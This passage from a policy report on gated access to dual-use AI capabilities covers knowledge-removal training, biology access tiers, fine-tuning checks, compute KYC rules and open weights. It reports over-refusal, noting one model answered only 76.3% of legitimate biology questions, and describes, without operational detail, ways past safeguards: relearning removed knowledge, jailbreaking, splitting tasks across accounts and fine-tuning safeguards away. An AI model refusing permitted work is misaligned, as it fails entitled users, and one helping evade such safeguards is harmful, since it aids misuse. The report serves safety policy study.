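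With data filtering, by comparison, a developer leaves a subject out of the training data. Filtering is hard to get around because the model never learned the material, but each combination of subjects requires training a separate model, which would be far too expensive at the scale of a leading model.

For the main experiment, Roland and colleagues used models with 800 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. The researchers trained five models on filtered data, one with none of these subjects and four with one each. A single GRAM model, with the right modules switched on, performed about as well as each of the five and took a fifth as much training as all five together.

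The scores compare each model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means a model predicts text as well as the ordinary model did at the end of its training, and 0.5 means as well as it did halfway through. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to cover, and filtering scored 0.96. On stories about deadlines, one topic that both were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. These scores are far above zero because a model not trained on stories about deadlines can still predict many of the words in them from its training on other stories.

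The researchers then tried to restore the missing subjects by training the models on a small sample of the removed material. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An "unlearning" method, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, lost most of its effect. The test simulates an attack by someone with limited means. Someone with much more data could probably recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

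When half of the training texts had no subject label, GRAM removed much more knowledge of the subjects that the models were supposed to lack than filtering did. GRAM scored 0.60 on those subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This could be an advantage, because a developer can't expect to label every virology text on the internet. The modules also worked well together, so four of them give 16 possible combinations. Adding small adapters to a filtered model is cheaper to run than separate models. This method matched GRAM in the main experiment but got worse when several adapters were on at once.

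The results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of their ability in a removed subject, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A provider would therefore have to test whether the remaining ability was dangerous, even if removing the module had worked as intended.

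The experiments also measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone make a virus or break into a network. It is unclear how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

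A provider using GRAM would still need the credential check to decide who gets the virology module. GRAM is less precise than Wybitul's framework because the provider chooses the modules before a question arrives. An approved laboratory would therefore have the virology module for every question, harmless or not.

Other proposals have similar aims. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes adjustable limits on how much of a model's internal capability each user can access. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a secret key that unlocks restricted skills. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a marker that the provider controls, and the model refuses unless the marker is present.

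### Which biology to open, and to whom

Classifiers and modules both depend on someone deciding which knowledge to restrict. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose three categories for biology.

| Category | Examples | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens; evading the screening of DNA orders | Remove from training data and refuse, except for vetted researchers who test the safeguards |
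| Biomedical dual-use research | Detailed virus engineering methods; measuring the quantity of a pathogen | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | Ordinary laboratory techniques; general or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

Unlike Wybitul's example, this scheme has a category that ordinary scientific credentials do not give access to. This restriction is sensible where very few scientists need the knowledge and a single mistake could be catastrophic. For example, a vaccine developer may need to engineer a virus but hardly needs advice on evading DNA screening.

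Who could get an answer to the viral protein question depends on where experts draw the lines. Wybitul would require a biosafety certificate for it. Under the BioTIER categories, a general explanation would probably be open to everyone, but detailed advice on altering a protein to escape antibodies would not. A category may therefore need to specify the level of detail as well as the subject.

Marshall and colleagues also tested how existing models treat these categories. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions, 398 in the two restricted categories and 144 in the open one. The researchers put them to 52 models between April and July 2026, without any special access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions, the most of any model, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the open questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

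A verified-access program could help most with models like Sonnet 4.6, which refuse many honest users. It would do little about misuse of a model like DeepSeek-V3.1, because someone who can already get an answer has no reason to apply for permission. The availability of such models also limits what careful providers can achieve alone, although a weaker model's answers may be wrong. The test did not measure accuracy.

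### Gains for users and losses for safety

Wybitul argues that access controls can help legitimate users without reducing safety. If a provider asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse, users are no worse off, because they can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are and get the answer. The provider can make the verification strict enough to deter nearly all attackers.

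The argument is strong for users but weaker for safety. An access system lets through an attacker with a genuine certificate, whom a refusal would have stopped. This loss of safety may be small and well worth accepting. Safety may improve if the provider also restricts knowledge that is open today, but honest users would then have to prove something they don't have to prove now.

How much users gain depends on how accurately the software classifies answers. If it wrongly restricts a harmless answer, a verified immunologist can still read it because the certificate gives access to that category, but the retired virologist without a certificate is refused as before. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, since anyone can read an answer that should be restricted but that the software misclassifies as ordinary biology. Marshall and colleagues found one especially risky theme, which they do not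 name, on which most of the 52 models answered every question.

Models can get better at classifying questions without refusing more harmless ones. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the open ones hardly changed. But GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the restricted questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period, so a provider has to keep testing whether its models distinguish restricted questions from open ones.

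Credentials also have to be hard to fake or borrow. A $2 fee per account would not by itself deter a determined company, since the total for the almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would have been about $50,000. Finding thousands of people willing to show their passports would be a much bigger obstacle. Biosafety certificates are harder to get, but scientists can share their logins, and a certificate does not reveal what its holder intends. Marshall and colleagues list these among the problems that providers must still solve before they can safely open the middle category.

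Harmful tasks that can be split into harmless-looking parts are the hardest problem. Wybitul proposes restricting the parts. Someone who wants a virus that escapes the immune system would need a certificate for the viral protein question, even if they asked nothing else suspicious. This works only if at least one essential part falls in a restricted category. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful tasks may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs. For those, the provider would have to restrict basic material such as textbook immunology or look for suspicious combinations of questions.

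Harmful combinations of requests are difficult to detect when an attacker uses many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing activity across accounts catches such attacks earlier, though the advantage shrinks as ordinary traffic grows. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that records of requests must be supplemented with something else, such as a reliable way to link accounts or permission limited to a particular task.

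Identity checks could provide that link, even though they reveal nothing about intent, because a person who has to use the same passport for every account can't easily pose as ten different people. But if a provider checks identity only before giving restricted answers, someone could still use anonymous accounts to collect every part of a task when none of the parts is restricted.

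## Fine-tuning rights, model weights and computing power for training

Classifiers, modules and identity checks all work best when the provider runs the model each time the customer uses it. Some customers also want to fine-tune an existing model, rent computing power to train a new one, or get their own copy of the weights. The provider can't supervise these kinds of access as closely, and it can't revoke some of them.

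| Grant | What the provider can observe | What it can stop | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The training data, the tuned model, and its use unless the provider has agreed not to keep records | New training and all use of the tuned model | Answers already received |
| Rented computing power | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | Further computing | Any model the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere |
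| Downloaded weights | The download, and who asked for it if there was an application | Future downloads from its own site | The model, with every change the customer makes to it |

### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

A hospital that wants discharge letters in its own format can upload a few hundred good examples. The provider trains a version of its model on them and runs it on its own machines, so the hospital never holds the weights. The provider can inspect the examples before training, test the model afterwards and watch how the hospital uses it. Testing matters even when the customer is honest, because fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

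Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on the fine-tuning of GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. Before training, software scans the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any of this material exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and refuses to deploy it if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't adjust these thresholds, even if they have changed the filters on their other models. The only evaluation result Microsoft keeps is whether the model can be deployed. This suits customers with confidential data, such as hospitals, but leaves investigators with less evidence if the model later causes harm.

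OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer learns which categories failed and can correct the data. Most categories concern content such as harassment, sexual material and self-harm. None is devoted to hacking or biology, although one for illicit acts, which OpenAI illustrates with shoplifting, would cover some of both. These tests may be adequate for older models, but they would be a weak basis for letting customers retrain a model that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity.

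Both companies apply these checks to any customer who wants to fine-tune. Who the customer is starts to matter with stronger models and methods. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a scoring rule, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the method as generally available for the o4-mini model but invitation-only for GPT-5, and tells interested customers to contact their Microsoft account team. The restriction may have as much to do with scarce computing capacity as with risk. Still, there is a safety reason to be more careful with this method, because what the model learns depends on the scoring rule, so Microsoft would find out less by scanning the training examples alone.

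OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning by shutting out newcomers first. This rule is also customer-based, but it depends on whether a customer has fine-tuned before, not on whether they did so responsibly. A careless company that tuned a model in April could keep training, while a careful hospital that arrived in June could not start. Safety does not seem to have been the main motive, since Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI told developers its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

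The wind-down also shows that a host can withdraw access to tuned models as well as the right to train new ones. When OpenAI retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, customers' tuned versions will stop working too, eight days after the last customers lose the right to start new training. Some customers may be able to keep their models running longer on dedicated capacity. Microsoft set a deadline of March 31, 2026, for new customers who wanted to tune GPT-4o, and will keep tuned GPT-4o models running until March 31, 2027.

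Google limits fine-tuning partly by choosing which models customers can tune. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to start a job from the company's ordinary cloud console or through its programming tools. But in spring 2026, a customer asked on Google's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to replace a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down in June. The customer wrote that no Gemini 3 model could be tuned at the time. A provider that offers fine-tuning only on its older models needs to know much less about the customers who tune them.

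NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for customizing models, says in its safety framework that it plans to restrict customers from freely tuning frontier models without safeguards. It is hard to know what this means for a particular customer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and they found that vague commitments made the companies' decisions difficult to predict.

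### Microsoft's applications for less filtering or monitoring

A customer who only wants fewer refusals may not need to retrain a model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and others through its cloud service, where every customer can adjust how strictly the filters respond. Customers must apply to Microsoft to turn the filters partly or fully off. They must submit a second form to change abuse monitoring, which looks for misuse and can lead to a human reading their prompts. The criteria for turning monitoring off are stricter for some advanced models.

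This is a combined trigger. A customer that wants weaker safeguards faces extra scrutiny, and it can apply only if it has a Microsoft account team or belongs to an eligible program. A large hospital group may well have an account team, but a small clinic with the same software and an equally good reason probably doesn't, and it can't make up for that with better evidence.

Separate forms make sense because filtering and confidentiality are different needs. A hospital that sends patient records through a model may want nobody at Microsoft to read them but have no objection to the filters. Its security team may mainly need fewer refusals. If one approval covered both, Microsoft would give each of them an exemption it had not asked for.

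Microsoft acknowledges that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. It still notifies customers when its systems detect possible abuse, and expects them to respond if they want to avoid an interruption. Customers with modified monitoring therefore remain under some oversight, but Microsoft relies more on automated systems and on the customers' own explanations.

There is little public information about how Microsoft decides. *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025) reports that Microsoft told one applicant in 2025 that a review would take about ten business days. *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025) is from another customer, who had wanted the filters removed completely because they caused constant problems. Two forum posts can't establish how often Microsoft refuses applicants or whether it refuses the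 right ones.

### Identity checks for rented computing power

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. The cloud company knows how much computing power a customer has used, because it bills by usage, but it does not choose or test the model and may not know what the customer is training.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to use this information. The US government would set a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations, and cloud companies would have to identify customers who exceeded it. The calculation is simple:

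operations = chips × seconds × operations per chip per second

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer with 20,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. A hospital that trained a small model on eight of the same chips for a week would use about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth as many. A threshold anywhere near 10^26 would not cover the hospital.

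When a customer rented more computing than the threshold, the cloud company would collect information about the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The customer's identity could also lead to refusal, because the government could bar companies on its Entity List, a list of organizations subject to special export restrictions, from renting that much computing.

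Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would reduce American cloud companies' sales and push China to rely on its own technology. They also argued that renting out chips is safer than exporting them, because a cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. A seller can't retrieve an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one powerful system.

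Cutting a customer off stops further computing but does not undo what the customer has already done. Once a training run is finished, the customer can copy the weights to another computer, so the check has to come before or during the run. A customer can also fairly easily split a large run between cloud companies so that each sees only part of the total. For this reason, Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to cooperate with each other and with the government, and asked for guidance on how the companies could share information without breaking antitrust law. They left open whether technology companies that train models in their own data centers should keep similar records.

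The proposal covers training but not the computing power needed to run a finished model. Someone who rents chips to run or fine-tune another company's model would normally stay far below the threshold.

### The American cloud rules of 2024 and 2026

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that combined a customer-based trigger with a capability-based one. A 2021 executive order had told the department to propose identity checks for foreigners who open or keep accounts with American cloud infrastructure providers. A second order, on AI, had added concerns about large models.

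The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers however little computing they used. A Malaysian hospital renting backup space would have had to identify itself, while an American company could have trained an enormous model without this check. The proposal would also have required providers to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. This duty had a combined trigger because it depended on both the customer and the training run.

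The duties would have extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. This addressed the same problem that correspondent banks have with customers they never meet. The proposal would also have let the government use special measures to restrict malicious actors' access to American cloud infrastructure.

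A rule for foreign customers still burdens domestic ones somewhat, because a provider has to learn something about every customer to know which are foreign. Anthropic lacked that information in June 2026, when it shut down two models for everyone.

The proposal does not seem to have become law. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on training runs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a tracker of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version seems to have appeared since then.

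The US government has extended its export controls to remote computing. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a BIS interim final rule requires a license for advanced computing equipment used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. This is another combined trigger, since it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based and how much computing the data center provides.

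The remote-access requirement covers companies like the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company, but it applies only at a significant amount of computing power and allows for a license. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes the subsidiary completely. A data center operator now has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, as Anthropic does.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because someone might divert them. It excludes qualifying American-owned recipients but requires reporting by the exporter. The government is stricter here because chips leave its control when they leave the country. A Malaysian company that wants its own chips may therefore need a license even if it has no Chinese owner or customers.

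### Why computing thresholds miss capable models

A computing threshold uses the size of a training run to estimate what the finished model can do. The 2023 order on AI provisionally set its threshold for large models at 10^26 operations. Three years later, many of the models it was meant to cover would fall below that threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the paper that better methods had contributed more than extra computing to recent gains in capability.

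Egan and Heim had expected training to become more efficient and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. A lower threshold would catch more capable models but require checking more customers. At 10^25 operations, a developer with 2,000 of the chips in the earlier example would reach the threshold in about 145 days, and far more companies and research centers can afford 2,000 chips than 20,000. It would also be impossible to tell from the number of operations whether they were training a model to write exploits or to forecast the weather.

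Thresholds can still help a government find out who is doing large-scale AI development. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a cloud company can measure it without reading anyone's data. Having to be identified is a small burden for a customer, so a rough measure may be good enough to decide which customers to identify. A rough measure is much less suitable for deciding who may have a finished model, because by then the developer can test the model directly.

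### When one recipient can supply everyone

When Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, it tried to control who received the weights. It approved researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, and allowed only noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan, which let people download them without Meta's approval.

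A little arithmetic shows why this was likely to happen. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient of a model's weights had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 87% with 200. Better vetting that halved the risk per recipient would still leave about a 63% chance with 200. Real recipients would differ in risk, but the chance of a leak would still grow with their number. A leak is also harder to contain than misuse of a hosted model, because a provider can close a dishonest customer's account, while one dishonest recipient of the weights can supply everyone else.

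The copies are also easy to change. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to businesses as well as researchers.

Google DeepMind used a similar customer rule for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. In November 2024, it offered academics the weights on request for noncommercial use. Google decides on each application at its own discretion, and recipients may not share the weights. A chemist at a drug company therefore could not get the weights that a university chemist could, even to study the same protein.

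This rule probably works better than Meta's because its purpose seems largely commercial. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. A competing drug company has patents and a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to build a research program on weights it has no right to use. Those concerns would not deter someone who wanted to design a toxin. Even the commercial restriction soon mattered less, because in the same month researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model with comparable accuracy that companies could use without applying to Google.

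Checking customers before releasing model weights can keep honest companies from getting them, but it does little to prevent misuse once copies or substitutes circulate. The developer therefore has to decide whether it would be acceptable for anyone to have the model, which depends on what the model can do.

The model also has to be judged without its safeguards, because recipients can fine-tune them away. OpenAI did this before it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's High capability level. Testing how often the original model refused dangerous requests would have been much less informative.

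The same rating can justify different decisions about different kinds of access. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public despite its Critical rating, but relies on classifiers and monitoring that a user with the weights could leave out.

Companies released several large open models in late 2026. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on the test.

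The gap between Ergo and Opus 5.5 is part of the case for an open release, because an attacker gains less from a weaker model, especially if similar ones are already available. But a coding score is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and Amazon can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a way to make Ergo much better at attacks.

Open weights would also help the hospital with the flaw in its records software, because its security team could run the model on the hospital's own computers and ask about the flaw without revealing it to any outside company. This may not be practical with the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, so the hospital would probably have to rent the machines. The cloud company would then know that the hospital was using a lot of computing power, but it wouldn't need to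 see the prompts.

A developer that is unsure about a model can offer it as a hosted service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if the risks prove manageable. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer check who gets them.

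## The designs compared: misuse stopped, users burdened and ways to fail

The table below compares the main cases. The last two columns cover what happens after approval, because a provider that can monitor a customer and withdraw access can still correct a mistake.

| Case | Trigger | Check | What the customer gets | What the provider can see afterwards | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
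| Mexican bank accounts | Product | More documents for larger accounts | Higher deposit limits | Deposits and payments | The account |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Customer | Location and ownership | Any Claude model | Account activity, though not who is behind a false account | Future access |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Capability | Selection by Anthropic, largely for the importance of the organization's software | Claude Mythos Preview | Use of a hosted model | Future access |
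| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Combined | Identity or business details, with more evidence for higher tiers | Fewer blocks on security work | Prompts and answers, except from exempt organizations | Future access |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Combined | Identity, account security and approved uses | Fewer refusals and, in Red, specialist models | Use of the models, with possible limits on zero data retention | Future access |
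| GPT-Rosalind | Combined | The institution, its research and its controls | Less restricted biology models | Signs of misuse, mostly after the fact | Future access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Capability | The training data and the tuned model | A model trained on the customer's data | The data, and use unless the provider keeps no records | The tuned model and the right to train |
| American rule on remote computing, November 2026 | Combined | A license, depending on where the customer or its parent is based | Large amounts of advanced computing | The amount of computing | Further computing, but not a finished model |
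| Meta's first LLaMA release | Capability | Research affiliation | Weights | Nothing after the download | Nothing |

In most of these cases, what the customer asks for triggers the scrutiny, and facts about the customer decide the outcome. Anthropic's ownership rule is an exception because it applies even to a company that only wants help proofreading letters. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider mainly examines the data and the finished model, so the customer's identity matters much less.

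The cases differ most in what happens after approval. According to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, both Daybreak tiers require continuous monitoring and legally binding agreements, so OpenAI can still act if it approves the wrong person, whereas Meta had to judge each researcher correctly the first time.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 100,000 accounts, and 10 of them belong to malicious users. The users of 2,000 accounts, including 8 of the malicious ones, want to use an advanced function, such as help with writing exploits. The provider has a check that stops 80% of malicious users but wrongly refuses 5% of other users. A malicious user does 100 units of harm with the function and 1 unit with the ordinary model.

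The provider could check every account at sign-up and turn away anyone who fails, or check only the people who apply for the function and let those who fail keep using the ordinary model.

| Step | Check everyone | Check only applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate users refused | 5% of 99,990, about 5,000, who lose all access | 5% of 1,992, about 100, who lose only the function |
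| Malicious users who get the function | 20% of 8 = 1.6 | 20% of 8 = 1.6 |
| Harm with the function | 1.6 × 100 = 160 | 1.6 × 100 = 160 |
| Malicious users with only the ordinary model | 20% of 2 = 0.4 | 6.4 refused applicants + 2 who never applied = 8.4 |
| Harm with the ordinary model | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 8.4 × 1 = 8.4 |
| Total harm | 160.4 | 168.4 |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of users. With no check, the harm would be 8 × 100 + 2 × 1 = 802 units, so both designs prevent most of it. Checking everyone prevents 8 more units of harm, but it takes 98,000 more checks and shuts out about 4,900 more legitimate users.

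Whether those 8 units are worth the trouble depends on how bad it is to refuse someone wrongly. Suppose each wrongful refusal counts as 0.02 units of harm, so that fifty of them equal one misuse of the ordinary model. The refusals then add 100 units to the first design and 2 to the second, bringing the totals to 260.4 and 170.4. Checking only applicants is clearly better, even before counting the burden of the checks themselves. Using the same figure for both designs somewhat overstates the harm from the second, because losing one function is usually a smaller loss than losing the whole account.

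The ranking reverses if the ordinary model is also dangerous and a malicious user can do 50 units of harm with it. Checking everyone then leaves 160 + 0.4 × 50 = 180 units of harm, while checking only applicants leaves 160 + 8.4 × 50 = 580. With refusals included, the totals are 280 and 582.

The reason is easier to see with letters. If misuse costs A with the function and h without it, the harm is

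check everyone: 1.6A + 0.4h

check only applicants: 1.6A + 8.4h

The difference is 8h, so it depends only on the ordinary model. Both designs put the same eight dangerous applicants through the same check, so a more dangerous function is no reason to check people who don't want it. It may be a reason to use a better check or to withhold the function from everyone. Given the burden assumed for a refusal, checking everyone becomes the better design once ordinary misuse does a little over 12 units of harm.

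The value of h also depends on how well the safeguards hold. In the second design, a refused applicant still has an account and can try to get the function by jailbreaking the ordinary model. If about 14% of the refused malicious users succeeded, the extra harm would cancel the advantage of checking fewer people. A provider that relies on a capability trigger therefore has to test its filters at least as carefully as it checks its applicants.

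### Error rates and rare attackers

Even a fairly accurate check mostly refuses innocent people when attackers are rare. Among the 2,000 applicants, 1 in 250 is malicious. The check refuses about 106 applicants, of whom about 6, or roughly 1 in 17, are malicious. Among all 100,000 accounts, 1 in 10,000 is malicious, and about 1 refusal in 626 is correct. The check is equally accurate in both designs, but the capability trigger applies it to a group with forty times the share of malicious users.

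A real customer trigger would usually select a group too. Suppose the provider checks only 5,000 accounts that look risky because of their country and age, and this group contains five of the ten malicious users, four of whom want the function. The provider wrongly refuses about 250 people. The total harm is 481.2 units, because four malicious users outside the group get the function without any check. If the group contained all ten malicious users, the harm would fall to 160.4 units. A customer trigger can work well if it predicts who is dangerous, but people who know the rule can try to look as if they are outside the group. The Chinese labs that reached Claude through resellers did this on a large scale.

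A combined trigger lets the provider use a stricter check where it helps most. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants are established organizations, including 1 malicious user, and the other 1,000 are unknown, including 7 malicious users. A stricter check stops 95% of malicious users but wrongly refuses 15% of legitimate users.

| Who faces the stricter check | Total harm | Legitimate applicants refused |
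|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 168.4 | About 100 |
| Unknown applicants only | About 64 | About 199 |
| All applicants | About 50 | About 299 |

The first hundred extra refusals prevent about 104 units of harm, and the next hundred prevent about 15. If each refusal does 0.02 units of harm, even the second hundred are worthwhile. Sparing established organizations makes sense only if wrongly refusing one does more than about 0.15 units of harm. That is plausible for a hospital trying to protect its patient records, but much less so for a company that wanted the function out of curiosity.

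In the simple design that checks only applicants, 160 of the 168.4 units of harm come from the one or two malicious users whom the provider approves. Better checks and closer monitoring of approved customers would therefore help far more than checking more people. If the check stopped 90% of malicious users instead of 80%, the harm would fall to 89.2 units with no extra checks.

Repeated attempts work in the opposite direction. If a malicious user could apply three times and each result were independent, the chance of getting through at least once would be

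1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

Second chances also help honest applicants. Under the same assumption, only about 1 in 8,000 would fail all three times. The assumption overstates how much retrying helps in both cases, since a provider can recognize a returning applicant, and a researcher without an employer will keep failing a check that requires one. But the calculation still shows why an appeal should bring in new evidence or a different reviewer, and why a provider needs some way to tell that two applications come from the same person.

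Some errors occur even when the provider judges an applicant correctly. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns that approval belongs to a specific organization ID, so an approved tester who works from a personal workspace will still be blocked. The provider may count this tester as a success even though their requests are refused.

The real error rates may be much better or worse than 80% and 5%, and Anthropic has not published its own. The share of malicious applicants that a provider approves is especially hard to measure, because the provider learns only about the ones it later catches.

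### What negligence law would ask

American negligence law similarly compares a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Its best-known formula comes from the federal appeals judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). The case concerned a barge full of flour that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The attendant had left the barge 21 hours before it broke loose. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept it afloat.

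Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He did not require an attendant at all times, because the danger varied with the weather and how crowded the harbor was, and he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

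In the invented example, it makes sense to apply the formula to each additional precaution. Checking applicants prevents 633.6 units of harm and adds about 2 units of burden through wrongful refusals. Extending the check to everyone adds about 98 units of burden. A provider could reasonably decline to do this if the ordinary model is fairly safe, because the extension would prevent only 8 more units of harm. If the ordinary model is dangerous, the extension would prevent 400 more units, and declining would be hard to defend.

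The formula is also a reason to use combined triggers. Expected harm is the probability of misuse multiplied by the size of the loss. Who the customer is mostly affects the probability, and what the provider grants mostly affects the loss, so a provider that looks at only one of them can badly misjudge the expected harm.

Negligent entrustment is a more specific rule about giving something to a person unfit to use it safely. *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities* (Viorst, 2018) sets out two versions from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Section 308 applies if the supplier "knows or should know" that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk, and Section 390 applies if the supplier "knows or has reason to know" it.

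Section 390, which Colorado courts have generally used, has a "reason to know" standard, which does not require the supplier to look for unknown facts. Under it, a car seller can be liable for selling to a dangerous driver only if the seller knows that the buyer drives dangerously. An AI company that never asks its customers anything might therefore be safer from liability under section 390 than one that asks and overlooks a warning. Section 308 would give the company more reason to ask, because its "should know" standard creates a duty to make reasonable inquiries.

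Neither section was written for hosted software. Section 390 covers a "chattel", or movable object, and requires physical harm. Section 308 also covers an activity under the supplier's control, which seems closer to a model running on the provider's own computers. In *Vince v. Wilson*, a Vermont court read section 390 as covering sellers as well as people who lend things. Viorst explains that, under a Colorado precedent, a supplier who controlled an object when handing it over can be liable even without any control later. A developer that releases a model's weights might therefore still be liable even if it cannot recall them, but it is unclear whether publishing them for everyone counts as entrusting them to anyone.

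Courts have also been reluctant to make ordinary sellers screen their customers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan quotes the newer Restatement (Third), which treats the retail sale of cars and firearms as socially acceptable and says judges should review claims over such sales before they reach a jury. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether a buyer has a valid license. A company that sells an ordinary chatbot without asking for ID could likewise argue that it has no duty to screen customers, though the argument would be weaker for a model the company had itself rated as dangerous.

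Ramakrishnan writes that it is "not clear" how much liability developers should face for foreseeable misuse, but rejects the view that they should face none. He gives the example of a university that gets a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that the developer should be liable for a resulting misdiagnosis unless it had some reason to suspect the university would be careless, a condition close to the entrustment test.

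### Lawsuits over ordinary ChatGPT

Several current lawsuits concern people who used ChatGPT without any special access. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that families had filed seven suits accusing OpenAI of negligence for failing to alert the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". According to Weichel (2026), OpenAI had banned the account, but the shooter opened a second one. By September there were dozens of suits, and OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss them, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

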